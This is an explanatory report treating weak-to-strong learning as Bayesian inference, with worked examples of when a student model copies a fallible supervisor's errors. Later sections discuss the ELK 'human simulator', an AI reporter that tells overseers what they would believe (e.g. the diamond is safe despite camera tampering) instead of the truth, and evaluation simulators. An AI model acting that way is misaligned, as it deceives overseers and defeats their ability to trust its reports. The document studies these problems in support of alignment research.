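# Weak-to-strong learning as Bayesian inference: a prior over concepts updated by weak labels

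## Weak supervision as a problem of Bayesian inference

Weak-to-strong learning is the training of a capable machine-learning model, the student, on labels from a less capable, fallible supervisor, which can be a smaller model or a person. Any label the supervisor gives, right or wrong, is called a weak label. The student has normally already been pretrained to predict text on a very large corpus. Sometimes it ends up more accurate than the supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. The Bayesian account of this outcome treats training as inference. Pretraining gives the student a prior, a set of probabilities over the rules that the labels might follow, and the weak labels are evidence that shifts those probabilities.

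The setting got its name and standard form from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). People may one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot check, such as a million lines of intricate code. To study this problem early, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model (trained it further on one task) with correct labels, had it label new questions, and then fine-tuned a large model on those weak labels. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling for comparison. In nearly all the settings they tried, the large model trained on weak labels outperformed the small model, though often by much less than the ceiling allowed.

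### Two baselines for success

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, provide a concrete case. They had Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions about science and social situations. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a model more than twenty times as large, on a random selection of those answers, and did the same with a pair of models from another family, OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-13B. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

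| Student | Supervisor | Student before fine-tuning | Student after weak labels | Student after correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 |

Both students far outperform their supervisors, but this doesn't show how much the weak labels helped. Burns and colleagues measure success by the "performance gap recovered", the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers. From the figures above, that share is 97% for Qwen3-14B and 83% for OLMo2-13B. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning instead, and get 87% and 12%. OLMo2-13B was already 30 points ahead of its supervisor before fine-tuning, and the weak labels added less than one point.

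A student can outperform its supervisor without being a stronger model. In the same experiments, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 52.6% to 59.2% after training on its own answers. Perhaps the fine-tuning taught it little more than the form of the task.

Researchers disagree about which baseline defines success. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, require only that the student's expected error be strictly lower than the supervisor's. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, object that this comparison omits the strong model as it was before fine-tuning, and they require the student to beat that model too. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, set a stricter test for theoretical work. The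 student must converge on the correct answers as the amount of data grows, in a setting where neither the weak labels nor the original strong model would be sufficient alone.

The student's accuracy before fine-tuning is a baseline that reflects the prior alone, so a gain over it measures what the evidence contributed. The other baseline is the supervisor's accuracy. A student that had learned only to copy the supervisor would score the same as the supervisor, so a higher score is a sign that the student did not just learn to copy. OLMo2-13B scores well above its supervisor but only slightly above its own accuracy before fine-tuning.

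### Concepts, priors and evidence

A concept is a rule that assigns an answer to every input, and is one candidate for the rule behind the labels. The true concept, c*, is the one the trainers want the student to learn. The imitator, w, is the concept that reproduces the supervisor's answers, errors included. The two differ only on the inputs the supervisor gets wrong, and the share of such inputs is the weak error rate, ε.

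The prior P(c) is the probability the student gives to concept c before it receives any weak label. The likelihood P(D | c) is the probability of the observed labels D if c were the right concept. In everyday speech "likelihood" just means probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls the statisticians' narrower usage unfortunate but by now unavoidable. The posterior P(c | D) is the probability of the concept once the labels are in. Bayes' theorem connects the three:

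P(c | D) = P(c) × P(D | c) / P(D)

The divisor P(D) is the same for every concept and only makes the posteriors add up to one. A learner "conditionalizes" on the evidence when it adopts the posterior as its new set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents this as a requirement of rationality.

Suppose the task is to say whether a statement is true. The supervisor labels "Copper conducts electricity" yes, "The Moon is larger than the Earth" no, "Whales are fish" yes, and "Ice sinks in water" no. The third label is wrong. The student gives weight to three concepts: the true concept, the imitator and the lazy rule "always yes". Its likelihood assumes that each label independently agrees with whichever concept is right with probability 0.8.

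| Concept | Prior | Labels matched | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concept c* | 0.80 | 3 of 4 | 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 | 0.0819 | 0.77 |
| Imitator w | 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 | 0.0205 | 0.19 |
| "Always yes" | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.0256 | 0.0038 | 0.04 |

The imitator fits the labels best, and its probability almost quadruples. The true concept's probability falls slightly but is still the highest. If the student now weights each concept's answer by its posterior probability, "no" gets 77% of the weight on whales. The student therefore answers "no" despite having trained on the opposite label, which is a small example of weak-to-strong generalisation.

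The same update is easier to follow in bits. A bit is a factor of two in probability, so a concept that is 2^k times as probable as another leads it by k bits. The prior advantage, written Δ, is the lead of the true concept over the imitator before training:

Δ = log2( P(c*) / P(w) )

Here the true concept starts out 16 times as probable as the imitator, so Δ is 4 bits. The label on whales is four times as probable under the imitator (0.8 against 0.2), which reduces the true concept's lead by 2 bits. The other three labels are equally probable under both concepts, so they don't change the lead. The final lead is 2 bits, or 4 to 1, which matches the posteriors of 0.77 and 0.19. One more supervisor error would make the two concepts equally probable, and another would put the imitator ahead.

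Bits also measure how far training has moved the student as a whole. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it) compares a new distribution Q with an old one P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(c) × log2( Q(c) / P(c) )

The sum runs over all concepts. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows as Q puts more weight on concepts to which P gave little. Swapping Q and P generally changes the result, so the sum is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the four labels above it is 0.26 bits, a small move. A student that became certain of one concept c would have moved by log2(1/P(c)) bits, which is 0.3 bits for the true concept and 4.3 for the less probable imitator.

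### Why the student does not simply copy

By this arithmetic, a learner that weighs evidence correctly should end up copying its supervisor given enough labels, which makes the success of weak-to-strong learning look rather strange. A supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same question is itself a rule, so the imitator matches every label. Each supervisor error moves the odds from the true concept towards the imitator, and correct labels never move them back, because both concepts predict those labels equally well. As long as the imitator's prior is not zero, enough labels should make it more probable than the true concept. Burns and colleagues accept that, with unlimited data, their own procedure of fitting the weak labels directly should yield a perfect copy of the supervisor.

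They answer, informally, that the weak supervisor only has to elicit an ability the student already has, not teach it the task. A model that can write complicated code, they reason, should already be able to tell whether a piece of code does what the user asked. In Bayesian terms, pretraining has already made the true concept probable, so a modest number of mostly correct labels is enough to single it out before the errors add up to enough evidence for imitating the supervisor.

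Somerstep and colleagues formalized this intuition in 2024. They treat a language model as having a prior over latent concepts, which examples from the supervisor shift. Their formal model counts against plain fine-tuning on weak labels.

How much pretraining contributes to the prior is partly an empirical question. Yao and colleagues tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of two language-model families, Pythia and OLMo, and report that weak-to-strong generalisation fails early in pretraining and emerges later, as one would expect if pretraining supplies the prior. This does not show that pretraining is the only possible source, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge theoretical results in which students without pretraining beat their supervisors through regularisation (penalties that hold a model close to simple solutions) or architecture. "Prior" therefore has to cover every preference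 among concepts that the student brings to the labels, whatever its source.

The informal answer depends on the prior probabilities of the true concept and the imitator, and Burns and colleagues give reasons to suspect that both were more favourable in their experiments than they would be for future models. Nothing in particular would have led their strong models to represent a small model's behaviour, whereas future models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. That would raise the imitator's prior when the supervisor is human, which would shrink Δ. The test tasks also resemble material that people discuss online, so pretraining may have covered them at least indirectly. The true concept might have a much lower prior for abilities beyond any human example, which would also shrink Δ.

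The word "inference" also needs some care, because a neural network contains no list of concepts with a probability beside each. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* discusses this point carefully for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), pretraining on many tasks produces a network whose outputs approximate those Bayes' rule would give, although the network never runs the rule. Fine-tuning is a different process that changes the network's weights, so it may or may not also resemble a Bayesian update.

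### A running example

If a supervisor errs on 20% of inputs, ε = 0.2. If the true concept has prior probability 2^-20 (about one in a million) and the imitator has 2^-120 (about one in 10^36), the prior advantage Δ is 100 bits.

The error rate is realistic. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the weak model Qwen-1.8B scored 78.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and 79.1% on a two-choice version of the reading test CosmosQA. The much larger Qwen-14B reached about 90% on both after training on correct labels. The two priors are round numbers chosen for illustration. They can be read as description lengths, since an ideal code uses k bits to specify a concept of probability 2^-k. The true concept takes 20 bits. The imitator is the same rule plus a description of where the supervisor goes wrong, which takes another 100 bits. If the supervisor's errors followed a simple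 pattern, such as answering "yes" to every question that contains a negation, that description would be short and Δ would be far smaller.

With numbers in place, the informal answer turns into questions that have definite answers:

- How much prior mass does the true concept need? At one in a million it trails a great many other concepts at the start, and it has to overtake all of them as well as stay ahead of the imitator.
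- How many labels should the student get? Too few leave the true concept buried among its rivals, and too many let the supervisor's errors accumulate in favour of the imitator. The result also depends on the errors that the student's likelihood allows for. Had the student in the small example allowed for none, the single label on whales would have cut the true concept's probability to zero.
- Which bits come from where? Certainty about the true concept lies 20 bits from the prior, and certainty about the imitator 120. The weak labels have to supply the bits that pick out a concept, while the ability to apply it to new questions has to be in place already.

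## How much prior mass the true concept needs

Whether the true concept has enough prior mass depends on how its prior compares with each rival's and how fast the weak labels change that comparison. A prior of one in a million could therefore be enough or too little. For an ideal Bayesian student, we can calculate both the comparison and how fast it changes. The calculations below apply Bayes' rule to the running example and are illustrations, not published findings.

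### The odds after n labels

Suppose the student assumes that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the question and of all other labels. This assumed noise rate was 0.2 in the example with the whales. If a concept c fails to match k of the n labels, its likelihood is

P(labels | c) = η^k × (1 − η)^(n − k)

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, call this the standard way to convert a classifier, which only outputs answers, into a probability distribution that Bayes' rule can work with. Every mismatch lowers the logarithm of the likelihood by the same amount. The lead of the true concept over a rival c, in bits, is therefore

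log2( P(c* | labels) / P(c | labels) ) = log2( P(c*) / P(c) ) + (k_c − k_c*) × log2( (1 − η) / η )

where k_c and k_c* are the numbers of labels that the rival and the true concept fail to match. The factor log2((1 − η)/η) is the weight of a label, the most that one label can shift the odds. At η = 0.2 it is 2 bits.

As in that example, a label shifts the odds only if the two concepts disagree about the input. Let d be the share of inputs in this region of disagreement, and e the supervisor's error rate inside it. If there are only two possible answers, each label from the region matches exactly one of the two concepts: the true one with probability 1 − e, the rival with probability e. Per label, the true concept's lead grows on average by

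d × (1 − 2e) × log2( (1 − η) / η )

This is positive only when e is below one half, so the labels favor the true concept over a given rival only if the supervisor beats chance on the inputs where the two concepts disagree. The supervisor's accuracy on other inputs doesn't affect the comparison.

If the rule "always yes" has a prior of 2^-5, it starts 15 bits ahead of the true concept. The two disagree on half of all questions. If the supervisor errs on 20% of those, each label favors the true concept by an average of 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6 bits. The true concept catches up after about 25 labels, so a low prior is not much of a handicap against a rule like this.

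Another rival might be right about everything except questions with a double negative, which it always gets wrong. These make up 5% of inputs, and the supervisor errs on 70% of them. The true concept loses 0.04 bits to this rival per label on average, so a prior advantage of 8 bits is gone after about 200 labels. After that, the student gets every double negative wrong, although its supervisor, which is 80% accurate overall, got 30% of them right.

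Put more simply, the labels favour whichever concept mismatches fewer of them. Over many labels, the true concept mismatches a share ε and the rival mismatches a share ε + d(1 − 2e). Grünwald and Langford prove more generally that if the set of candidate concepts is simple enough, the posterior ends up on the concept with the lowest error rate *on the labels*. When the labels come from a fallible supervisor, that concept is the imitator, whose error rate is zero.

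### When the imitator takes over

When the rival is the imitator w, d equals ε and e equals 1, because the two concepts disagree only where the supervisor errs. The average change per label becomes −ε × log2((1 − η)/η), and the true concept stays ahead only while

Δ > n × ε × log2( (1 − η) / η )

In the running example, with η = 0.2, each label reduces the true concept's lead by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 bits on average, so its 100-bit lead from the prior lasts about 250 labels. The lead disappears at the supervisor's 50th error, which could easily come some 30 labels earlier or later because errors arrive irregularly.

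The odds shift abruptly, from about 1000 to 1 in favor of the true concept after 225 labels to about 1000 to 1 in favor of the imitator after 275. Testing the student after 200 labels would not reveal that this shift was about to happen.

The absolute prior of the true concept matters surprisingly little here. Suppose better pretraining raised it from one in a million to one half, while the imitator's prior stayed at 2^-120. The true concept's advantage would grow by 19 bits, enough for about 48 more labels. Because no prior can exceed one, raising it could never add more than 20 bits. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the imitator's low prior. The protection required grows in proportion to the number of weak labels, so the 13,000 that Burns and colleagues used in one experiment would require 5,200 bits.

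These figures assume that the student applies a 20% noise rate to every concept, which is unfair to the imitator. The imitator matches every label, yet the likelihood keeps treating each match as an event of probability 0.8, which costs it 0.32 bits a time. A more flexible student would let each concept have the noise rate that fits it best. The cost of the mismatches is then given by the binary entropy,

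h(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

which is the average number of bits needed to record whether an event of probability p happened. Grünwald and Langford show that a concept which mismatches a share p of n labels has, at its best-fitting noise rate, a likelihood of 2^(−n × h(p)). For the true concept that is h(0.2) = 0.72 bits a label, and for the imitator, whose best rate is zero, it is nothing. The advantage of 100 bits now lasts only about 139 labels.

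The same calculation can be expressed in terms of compression. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) studies learners that choose the concept allowing the shortest description of the labels. A description consists of the bits that specify the concept and the bits that list the labels it gets wrong. The true concept takes 20 bits plus the list, while the imitator takes 120 bits and needs no list. With 100 labels and 20 errors, the list takes 69 bits, so the true concept gives the shorter description, at 89 bits. With 200 labels and 40 errors, the list alone takes 141 bits, so the imitator's description is shorter. The two descriptions are equally long at about 144 labels, slightly more than 139, because the list is a little shorter than the entropy formula suggests.

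Burns and colleagues came close to setting Δ to zero in one experiment. They added a sentence to every question stating what the weak model believed the answer to be, so the student could imitate its supervisor just by reading. Ordinary training on the weak labels then recovered 0.2% of the performance gap on average, compared with roughly 20% on the original tasks. This result fits the formula but doesn't test its numbers, since nobody measured a prior or counted the labels needed to reach a crossing point.

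### Supervisors whose errors come in families

The student can copy some of the supervisor's errors and not others. These errors usually fall into families, and for each family there is a concept that reproduces only those errors and otherwise agrees with the true concept. Such partial imitators have shorter descriptions than the full imitator, which reproduces every error, so they have higher priors.

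Consider one family that covers a share f of all inputs and takes b extra bits to describe. Its partial imitator starts b bits behind the true concept and gains f × log2((1 − η)/η) bits per label. It draws level after

n = b / ( f × log2( (1 − η) / η ) )

labels. Errors that are cheap to describe and come up often are therefore the earliest to be copied.

To see the effect, split the running example's errors in two. On 12% of inputs the supervisor errs because it answers "yes" to any question that contains a negation, a pattern that takes 10 bits to describe. On the other 8% it errs because of mistaken beliefs about particular topics, such as the belief that whales are fish, and a list of these takes 90 bits. The totals are still 20% of inputs and 100 bits. At η = 0.2, the leads over the true concept develop as follows, in bits:

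| Labels | Copies negation errors | Copies topic errors | Copies both (the imitator) | Most probable concept | Its error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −90 | −100 | True concept | 0% |
| 20 | −5.2 | −86.8 | −92 | True concept | 0% |
| 100 | +14 | −74 | −60 | Copies negation errors | 12% |
| 250 | +50 | −50 | 0 | Copies negation errors | 12% |
| 600 | +134 | +6 | +140 | Imitator | 20% |

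The true concept loses its lead after about 42 labels, at roughly the fifth negation error. The student starts copying the topic errors as well only after about 563 labels. The count of 250 labels, derived from the full imitator alone, therefore overstates how long the true concept leads and understates how long complete imitation takes. Between these two points, the student already copies some of its supervisor's errors, but it still counts as a success by the usual measure because it errs on 12% of inputs and the supervisor errs on 20%.

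With best-fitting noise rates, both changes come earlier, at about 31 and 224 labels. The gap between them narrows because once the student has learned the negation errors, only 8% of labels disagree with its concept. Its noise rate drops, so each remaining mismatch is stronger evidence against that concept, which makes the next family of errors easier to learn.

How errors divide into families matters as much as how many there are. Li and Cai (2026) reach a parallel conclusion in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that learn a linear function of fixed features under squared error, with no priors involved. In their basic case, such a student inherits in full whatever part of the supervisor's error its features can express, and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors in two worlds have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the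 other, depending only on whether the large component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. In Bayesian terms, an inexpressible error is a family with infinite b. The analogy stops there, because a linear student of this kind either inherits an error component or filters it out, with no gradual transition, whereas a Bayesian student eventually adopts any error with a finite description, given enough labels.

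### Random errors

The analysis so far assumes that the supervisor's errors follow a pattern. If its 20% of errors were independent random flips, the student would be in much less danger. To match the flips, a concept must specify which labels are wrong. Among 250 labels, 50 errors can fall in about 2^177 ways, and the prior has to spread its mass over all of them. Whatever the prior, the concept with the right list of exceptions is therefore on average at least 177 bits less probable a priori than the true concept. Matching the 50 flips gains it only 100 bits of likelihood at the fixed noise rate of 0.2. With best-fitting noise rates it gains about 180, which roughly cancels the prior disadvantage. A systematic error pattern has to be described only once, and matching it keeps gaining bits as more labels arrive. Random flips don't help predict later ones, so the description must grow with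 each new batch of labels. Even a student that memorised the flips would still answer new questions correctly.

Grünwald and Langford cite a classical theorem that the posterior probability of the true concept converges to one as the number of labels grows. The theorem assumes that the true concept is one of a countable set of candidates and has a prior above zero, and that the labels are its answers with independent flips at a constant rate.

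Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the students used all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly. Students trained on their supervisors' labels were not substantially more accurate than the supervisors. The researchers then replaced the weak labels with correct labels, randomly flipping just enough of them to match the weak labels' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels were.

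The most telling experiment combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of one imitable supervisor. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor without the added flips. The student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the calculation predicts.

In a further experiment on language tasks, Burns and colleagues held the error rate fixed and varied only which labels were wrong. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, a pattern that takes very few bits to describe, students began copying the errors much sooner than when the errors came from a real weak model. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. This is the predicted order for error patterns that are equally frequent but take different numbers of bits to describe. The evidence is qualitative, though, because the number of bits each pattern takes for the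 student is a guess based on how simple the pattern looks to a person.

The contrast also appears in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for its own answers instead of being shown labels. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies training in which the automatic checker that gives the rewards makes mistakes. A Qwen model reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with an accurate checker and 84.0% with one that accepted a random 20% of wrong answers, but only 66.9% with one that accepted wrong answers whose relative error was below 1. An OLMo model reached 89.7% with the first faulty checker and 50.8% with the second.

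Some systematic errors do no harm. In another of these experiments, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Training went as it would have with an accurate checker, because the model never produced the word. This corresponds to a family with frequency zero, which gains no bits on the true concept, however short its description. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, likewise concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise if the model cannot gain reward from them. But reinforcement learning is only a loose parallel to weak labels, because the model's behaviour determines how often it meets an error.

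### Why no fixed advantage lasts

If the weak error rate is above zero, a larger Δ proportionally delays the point at which the imitator overtakes the true concept, but only an imitator prior of exactly zero prevents it. The partial imitators would also need zero priors, or the student would copy their errors one family at a time.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result without priors or label counts. They ask how to train an AI system to report what it believes, including on matters its trainers cannot check. In their model, an evaluator rewards answers that agree with its own best guess. An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every variation of its environment. They show that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an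 "evaluation simulator", which answers as the evaluator would. The theorem describes the end point that the Bayesian student reaches with unlimited labels. It does not cover the earlier period, when the student is capable enough to be useful and still more accurate than its supervisor.

A second theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers evaluators that make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then still produce an evaluation simulator, provided it is indifferent between all robustly capable agents. In the Bayesian calculation, too, error-free training labels (ε = 0) never change the odds between the true concept and the imitator. But a student whose prior favours the true concept is not indifferent. If Δ starts at 100 bits, it is still 100 bits after a million such labels. The prior alone therefore decides between the two, which makes a set of reliably labelled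 questions more valuable than its size suggests.

How long a finite advantage lasts in practice depends on how large Δ can be. If priors follow description lengths, the supervisor's size sets an upper limit on Δ, because a full copy of its weights is one description of the imitator. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 9.6 billion bits. At 0.4 bits a label, a student that had to learn all of those weights to imitate its supervisor would need about 24 billion weak labels, which could be more than anyone will ever collect. The true concept's advantage over a partial imitator can be much smaller, because a habit such as saying "yes" to negations can be described in a few bits without reference to the supervisor's weights.

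A prior of exactly zero on the supervisor's errors is harder to justify. Li and Cai's linear students do assign zero prior to errors outside their features. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the student's gains to an inability to fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. But a large language model can represent so many patterns that a complete inability seems unlikely. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agree less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones do. This suggests that the prior for imitating a small model is very low but not zero, since the students still copied some of the errors.

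Excluding the imitator would not guarantee success either. Grünwald and Langford construct a case in which one good concept mismatches 20% of the labels and infinitely many bad ones mismatch more. However many labels the student has, some bad concept will have matched all of them by luck, and if the prior falls off slowly enough along the list of bad concepts, that concept can be more probable than the good one. The Bayesian student can end up with an error rate near 36% on the labels, and more data does not lower it. Zhu and Srebro raise the worst case to 39% for a learner that picks the single shortest description. These worst-case constructions need both an extremely rich set of concepts and labels that differ from the good concept's by something other than independent flips, and we can infer little from them about how a typical pretrained prior would behave.

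### What the calculation takes for granted

The most consequential assumption is in the student's likelihood, which treats the supervisor's errors as independent flips. The supervisor actually repeats the same mistakes, and the student counts each repetition as new evidence for the imitator, which causes the steady loss of 0.4 bits. If the likelihood modelled the supervisor well enough to predict certain errors, the student would not have to treat them as evidence against the true concept.

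The supervisor is also assumed to answer consistently and to label questions from the same source as those the student will later face. If it gave different answers to the same question, no fixed rule could match all its labels, and part of its error would behave like random noise. With more than two possible answers, some labels match neither concept and leave the odds unchanged. The labels then help if and only if the supervisor gives the correct answer more often than the rival's answer where the two concepts disagree.

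Each count compares the true concept with only one rival. The true concept can therefore be more probable than the imitator without being the most probable concept overall, and the 42 labels before the negation errors take over may be too few to identify it.

The calculation describes a student that applies Bayes' rule exactly and counts each label once. Neural networks often train on the same labels repeatedly, and they can memorise random label errors that an ideal Bayesian student would have no reason to memorise. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes deep networks that first predict the true labels correctly, even on mislabelled examples, and later memorise the wrong labels. It also proves that a simple linear classifier does the same when trained for long enough on randomly corrupted labels. The length of training can therefore matter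 for a network as well as the number of labels, which is one reason practitioners may stop training early.

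## What the student assumes about the supervisor's errors

The threshold of 250 labels applies to a student that assumes its supervisor flips each label independently with 20% probability. A student with a different likelihood can infer a different concept from the same labels and prior.

### Three likelihoods

If the student allows for no errors at all (η = 0), the first wrong label permanently rules out the true concept, however good the prior. In the running example, the supervisor's first error comes at the fifth label on average. The true concept survives ten labels with probability 0.8^10, or 11%, and twenty with probability 1%. If the student allows for even a small error rate, η = 0.01, each mismatch subtracts only 6.6 bits, so the 100-bit lead lasts about 75 labels.

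If the student assumes that label flips are independent, a higher assumed flip rate η makes the true concept lose its advantage over the imitator more slowly. At η = 0.4, each mismatch with a label lowers a concept's log probability by 0.58 bits relative to a match, and the imitator becomes as probable as the true concept only after about 855 labels. But a higher η also makes the student slower to reject every other wrong concept, and at η = 0.5 it learns nothing from the labels.

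A more sophisticated student could assume that the errors have a structure. It would then weigh pairs, each made of a concept and an error pattern, where the pattern specifies the questions on which the supervisor gives the wrong answer. The prior of a pair is the prior of the concept times the probability of the pattern given that concept. Two pairs fit every label in the running example:

- the true concept plus the supervisor's actual errors, at 20 + 100 = 120 bits
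- the imitator plus no errors, at 120 + 0 = 120 bits

Both predict each label with certainty, so no label can change the odds between them. (The count ignores the bit or so needed to state that there are no errors.)

The two concepts don't start out level, however. Before training, the student pairs the true concept with every possible error pattern, and together those pairs are 100 bits ahead of the imitator. The labels then eliminate nearly all of them, until only the pattern that the supervisor really follows is left. To trace the decline, suppose the student also entertains independent flips as an explanation until it has enough labels to identify the pattern. The true concept's lead over the imitator, in bits, is then roughly:

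| Labels | No errors allowed | Independent flips, η = 0.2 | Structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| 50 | True concept eliminated | +80 | +64 |
| 100 | True concept eliminated | +60 | +28 |
| 250 | True concept eliminated | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | True concept eliminated | −100 | 0 |

If the student assumes structured errors, the true concept's lead still disappears after about 139 labels, as it did with best-fitting noise rates, but it falls no further than zero. The student is then undecided about whales, and any small difference in the prior permanently determines which concept it favors. If the prior makes it 1,000 times more probable that the trainers want the truth than that they want the supervisor's answers, the true concept stays 10 bits ahead no matter how many labels follow. If the student assumed independent flips instead, 25 labels would erase that 10-bit lead.

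### What can break the tie

Many other pairs of concept and error pattern also tie, because any concept fits the labels perfectly if the student can assume whatever supervisor errors it needs. A concept that copies only the negation errors takes 30 bits, and describing the remaining topic errors takes 90, for the same total of 120. Even "always yes" fits if the student assumes that the supervisor errs exactly when it labels an example "no". The concept takes 5 bits and the error pattern takes at most 120, so this description is at most 5 bits longer than the others.

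A student that expects errors to be rare can dismiss "always yes", because that theory implies that the supervisor is wrong on half of all questions. But the same expectation favors the imitator, which implies that the supervisor makes no errors. Confidence that the supervisor is fallible works better against the imitator. If the student gives a probability of one in 1,000 to a supervisor without errors, the imitator takes a permanent penalty of 10 bits.

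Knowing which mistakes people typically make does not by itself help the student favour the truth. Suppose pretraining has taught the student enough about human error that the supervisor's pattern takes 30 bits to describe instead of 100. The true concept plus these errors now takes 50 bits, but so does the imitator, which is the same rule with the same errors built in, so the two remain tied. For a student that assumes independent flips, the knowledge is harmful because Δ falls to 30 bits and the imitator becomes as probable as the truth after 75 labels. To favour the truth, the student would have to make the pattern probable as a pattern of *mistakes* without making "answer as people do" equally probable as the rule it should learn. The weak labels can't supply that distinction. Other evidence might, such as a second source of labels with different errors.

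If priors follow description length, a tie with the imitator is also the best result the true concept can get. Joining a description of the truth with a description of the errors gives a description of the imitator, so the imitator never takes more bits than the pair, apart from a small constant. It may take fewer if the supervisor's answers can be computed without computing the truth first.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

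The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, built a research programme around this possibility. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show if the system takes certain actions. People train a "reporter", an extra part of the network, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on answers that people gave after watching the video.

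The desired reporter is the direct translator, which looks up the answer in the predictor's own knowledge of the scene. The one to avoid is the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast the picture correctly. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. In this report's terms, the direct translator is the true concept and the human simulator is the imitator.

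Christiano and colleagues observe that any systematic error in the labels favours the human simulator, which can copy it. They discuss a case in which training takes a billion labels and no error is tolerable, so the error rate has to be around one in a billion. The running example allows a higher rate. At 2 bits per error, a 100-bit advantage offsets 50 errors however many labels there are, or one error in 20 million if there are a billion labels. To get errors down to such levels, they suggest that trainers count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that it is, train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter.

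Most of their report concerns labels without errors, where only the student's prior can separate the two reporters. Simplicity can favour either one. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, so its length depends only on the human. The direct translator can be shorter because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's model, but it gets longer as that model moves away from human concepts, for example if it uses atoms or fields where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how long it could become. If translation took 150 bits in the running example and simulation still took 120, the prior would favour the simulator by 30 bits before the first label. The shortcut breaks the tie in the wrong direction because it goes from the video to the person's belief without working out what happened.

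They then consider penalising computing time instead of length. This might work because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to repeat the person's reasoning for each question. They describe a counterexample here too, in which that reasoning is easy on all the training questions, but they think this one leaves much more hope. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses the later idea of rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A human simulator could also give such answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a possible world that fits the video.

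These arguments follow a worst-case method in which one person proposes a training strategy and another describes a conceivable predictor for which it fails. A successful counterexample shows that the strategy does not guarantee a direct translator. How often ordinary training would produce a human simulator is a separate, empirical question.

### Where the posterior settles when the likelihood is wrong

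A student that assumes independent flips has the wrong model of a supervisor that repeats its mistakes, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Under suitable conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the candidate whose predicted distribution over labels is closest in KL divergence to the distribution that actually generates the supervisor's labels.

For a supervisor that always answers the same question in the same way, the divergence is simply the average number of bits that a label costs under each concept. At η = 0.2 a match costs 0.32 bits and a mismatch 2.32, which gives:

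| Concept | Share of labels mismatched | Divergence per label |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0% | 0.32 bits |
| True concept | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| "Always yes" | 50% | 1.32 bits |

The differences between the rows are the rates found earlier by comparing concepts two at a time.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved an early version of the result. With enough data, the posterior is confined to a set of candidates that he called the "asymptotic carrier". This set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but it can contain several candidates if the model is wrong, and then the posterior need not converge. Suppose two concepts each mismatch 20% of the labels, but on different questions. Each label on which they disagree is equally likely to move the odds 2 bits toward either concept. After 1,000 labels, one concept typically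 leads by about 40 bits, so the student is almost certain of it without good reason, and may later become almost certain of the other. By contrast, the odds never move in the tie between the true concept plus errors and the imitator, because those two pairs agree about every label.

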